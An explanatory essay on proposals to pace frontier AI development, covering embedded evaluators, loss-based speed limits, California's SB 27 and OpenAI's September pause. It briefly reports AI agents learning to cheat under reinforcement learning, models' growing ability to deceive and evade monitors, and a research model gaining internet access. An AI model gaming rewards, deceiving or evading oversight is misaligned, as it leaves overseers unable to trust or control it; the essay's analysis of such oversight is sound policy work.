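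His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the developer was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify the other side's compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

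Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because developers would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't deceive anyone very well or act coherently as agents, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them. He believes one or two more years of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

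This argument makes the timing of a slowdown important. Christiano needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before some of his safety methods began to work, so a delay before then would have helped him little. A delay close to the dangerous level of capability is more useful but riskier to aim for, because nobody knows exactly where that level is. The extra time also helps only if developers use it for safety. A company could obey a limit on its models' capability while its researchers spend the delay preparing a more capable successor.

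In November, Amodei outlined a law that would build on this plan. Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit the embedded evaluators. The law would also regulate the pace of frontier development and set speed limits to keep AI from taking over all the work of improving itself. The government could block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

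He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His plan therefore lets capability keep rising, provided that companies take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Under this plan, developers owe more safety as their models become more capable, and they meet that duty mainly through delay.

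### Limits based on loss

A speed limit needs a speedometer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in November 2026. Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict text, then put it through later stages such as reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for doing tasks well. Pachocki would measure progress by pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before:

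Loss = average of −ln(p)

Perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A better model has a lower loss. If a model gave one token a probability of 50% and the next 12.5%, its losses are about 0.69 and 2.08, and its average loss is 1.39. This is a perplexity of 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens.

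As Kaplan summarises the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Alder might promise, for example, not to train a model with a loss below 0.80 until its monitors caught 99% of the sabotage its testers planted. It could then go down to 0.75, but would have to pass a harder test before going further. Of all the proposals, this ties capability to safety most directly, because Alder has to improve safety before each gain in capability.

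OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, the loss would have taken about seven years to fall as far as it now falls in one.

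According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that part of the acceleration could come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that the sample is small. The blog's author doubts that the measurement method explains the result. In an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Pachocki says that breakthroughs in pretraining over the next few months are a serious possibility, and that developers should "not train things that we cannot control".

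### What loss leaves out

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. One is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't change when RL improves a model after pretraining. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces some of Kaplan's figures, including scores on an index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
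|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss can miss capability gains for years, since OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later.

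Kaplan also objects that developers could cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, although the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one, such as training data that makes predictions slightly worse without making the model less useful. To catch such tricks, auditors could read the training code and data, and give the model a little extra training to bring out hidden abilities. Even honest developers might disagree about what counts as cheating, since some training methods don't aim at predicting the next token.

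The objection most relevant to safety is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to do more RL, which Kaplan says may be more dangerous. RL rewards a model for results, so the model can learn to cheat, as OpenAI's agents did. Mowshowitz thinks more RL reliably makes alignment worse, even when published alignment scores improve. Kaplan's figures show the scores getting worse, but he calls them only suggestive. The danger is plausible, though nobody has shown how large it is or compared it with the danger of unlimited pretraining.

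A developer can also keep finding better training methods while it waits, and then use them all at once. If Alder spends a year at the limit and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, it can jump ahead on the day the limit ends. A thief could sell the same methods to Birch, which never accepted a limit. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay is still worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the delay did good, and that developers could relax the limit gradually. They would prefer a version that also restricted work on better algorithms.

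They support Pachocki's proposal even in its current form, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, but they consider it weaker than other ways to slow down. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that RL could turn them into AI researchers better than any human. Those AI researchers could probably build even more capable systems without breaking the limit.

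Kaplan agrees that loss is a far better measure of capability than total training compute. According to oaoage, he would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Of these, the ability to evade monitoring measures the danger most directly. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities, so a developer would have good reason to stop when a model's ability to evade its monitors started to rise faster than the monitors improved.

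Any such limit also needs a clear safety milestone. If Alder's loss limit is exact but its milestone is only "adequate monitoring", Alder will be tempted to declare its monitoring adequate as soon as waiting becomes expensive. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it had to meet that standard.

### SB 27

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, was introduced in California on 7 December 2026 and would put pacing into law. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

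The bill would cap the share of computing power that a developer could use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. It would also bar a developer from using a model to automate research on more capable AI for a set period after the developer last changed the model's weights. During that period, the developer could still test the model, train it further, sell access to it and use it for safety work. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the delay.

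From July 2027, the state's emergency services office could also set a minimum amount of computing power for safety, or limit the rate of progress in other ways. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would review the cap and the delay every quarter. These reviews would let it correct a badly chosen percentage, an advantage over a fixed share written into a statute.

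The cap slows research straight away, while the delay matters more as AI takes over the research. Suppose Alder finishes a new model every two months and uses each one to help build the next. With a six-month delay, its researchers would have to rely on a model three generations old.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration of pacing, a company cuts capability research from 66% of its computing power to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. But capping the share doesn't cap the amount, because the company can add chips. With 100,000 chips, a company that made this cut would reduce its research from 66,000 chips to 20,000. If it then expanded to 330,000 chips, it could use 66,000 for research again without breaking the rule. A cap alone also doesn't make anyone safer, because the company could use all the freed chips to serve customers. A minimum share for safety would address this, but the amount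 it guaranteed would still depend on how many chips the company had.

Lifland and colleagues worry most that the cap and the delay exempt models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. As algorithms improve, Alder could build an equally capable model below that threshold and use it for research immediately. They think a new model below the threshold may already be better than the older, larger models that a delay of several months would allow.

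Developers would have to report how they divide their computing power, but independent verification would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Dean and Larsen think that a thorough audit could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat, but that their basic method of checking records would not be enough. Lifland and colleagues add that a developer could count operations in whichever way made its research look smallest, or let a startup outside the rules do the research.

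They estimate that the bill might gain a year, which they call quite optimistic. Newsweek points out that the bill could also conflict with the Great American AI Act, a draft federal law that would stop states from regulating model development.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI voluntarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

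The pause shows that a leading developer can stop at short notice and use the time to improve its safeguards. But it lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI had a specific fault to fix. A company that stopped until it understood its models' aims might have to wait years, with no clear restart date to give investors.

### The cost of waiting

A slowdown could lead to more deaths by delaying cures. Amodei, who supports a slowdown, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If faster progress would save two million lives a year, delaying all of it by one year would mean two million more deaths.

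The delay is still worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe enough. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, lowering its probability by one percentage point saves ten million lives on average, five times as many as would be lost to the delay. Lowering it by a tenth of a point saves only one million. Nobody can estimate the reduction that precisely, so people who agree on the value of medical progress can reasonably disagree about a slowdown.

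The harm from limits also depends on their design. Under SB 27, a hospital could use Alder's new model during the delay, because the delay applies only to AI research. A cap might free up chips for the hospital. These limits mainly harm patients who need a treatment that only a future model could find. A general pause on releases would be harder on everyone, because it would withhold models that developers had already built.

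The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed requiring developers to release a model to the public before using it for their own AI research. This would spread the benefits sooner, but Mowshowitz fears it would create perverse incentives. A developer eager to use a model in its own research might release it before finishing the safety tests.

### Rivals, China and antitrust law

Slowing down is more dangerous if less careful developers carry on, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause alone. Amodei applies the argument to countries too, and says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing American companies down together, restricting exports of advanced chips, and seeking an agreement with China.

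How much a country can slow down depends on its lead. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and a law halves their speed for a year. They make six months' worth of progress while their rivals make twelve, so their lead shrinks to two months. If the law lasted another four months, they would have no lead left. A lead therefore gives developers some extra time to work on safety, but they can use it only once. Better protection against theft would help keep the lead, since a rival that can copy the American developers' weights or algorithms doesn't need to develop its own.

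This is a strong objection to a long slowdown in one country, but a weaker one to a short delay near a dangerous level of capability. It also doesn't justify neglecting precautions that barely slow developers down. In White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support of SB 27, says companies largely aren't taking even basic precautions because they are afraid of falling behind.

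Antitrust law makes voluntary coordination harder. Competitors who agree to restrict what they produce may be breaking the law, even if they mean well, because such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Each company could instead adopt Pachocki's limits on its own, which looks less like an agreement, but it could then drop them as soon as a rival pulled ahead. A law such as SB 27 largely avoids the antitrust problem because companies would slow down to obey the state, without making a deal with one another.

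### Who sets the limits

Rules that leading companies help write may protect those companies. For example, a law that requires every developer to adopt tests Anthropic already runs would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

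The objection is less convincing for SB 27. Mowshowitz points out that the burdens fall on frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, leaving them worse off than smaller developers. A common limit on loss would also hurt the leader most, because the leader would have to stop while the others caught up. Companies can still try to influence which measure the law uses. For instance, a developer that relies on RL has a commercial reason to prefer a limit on pretraining, so legislators should not leave that choice to the companies.

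Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have no such power. They are also likely to earn far less than the people they check, so many may hope to work for the company later. If the company's funders pay them well enough to remove that temptation, the pay itself gives them a reason to be lenient. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

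OpenAI's unkept promise of computing power supports his general point, since no outside body could make the company deliver it. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence against that point, but METR could publish the review only because Anthropic chose not to veto it.

In his November essay, Amodei answers part of the criticism by asking for legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A government requirement makes it harder for a company to send auditors away, but the company can still choose a lenient firm. Under AB 1, the other Californian bill, the state would assign the evaluators instead. It would still have to pay them enough to stop the best ones from leaving for the companies they inspect.
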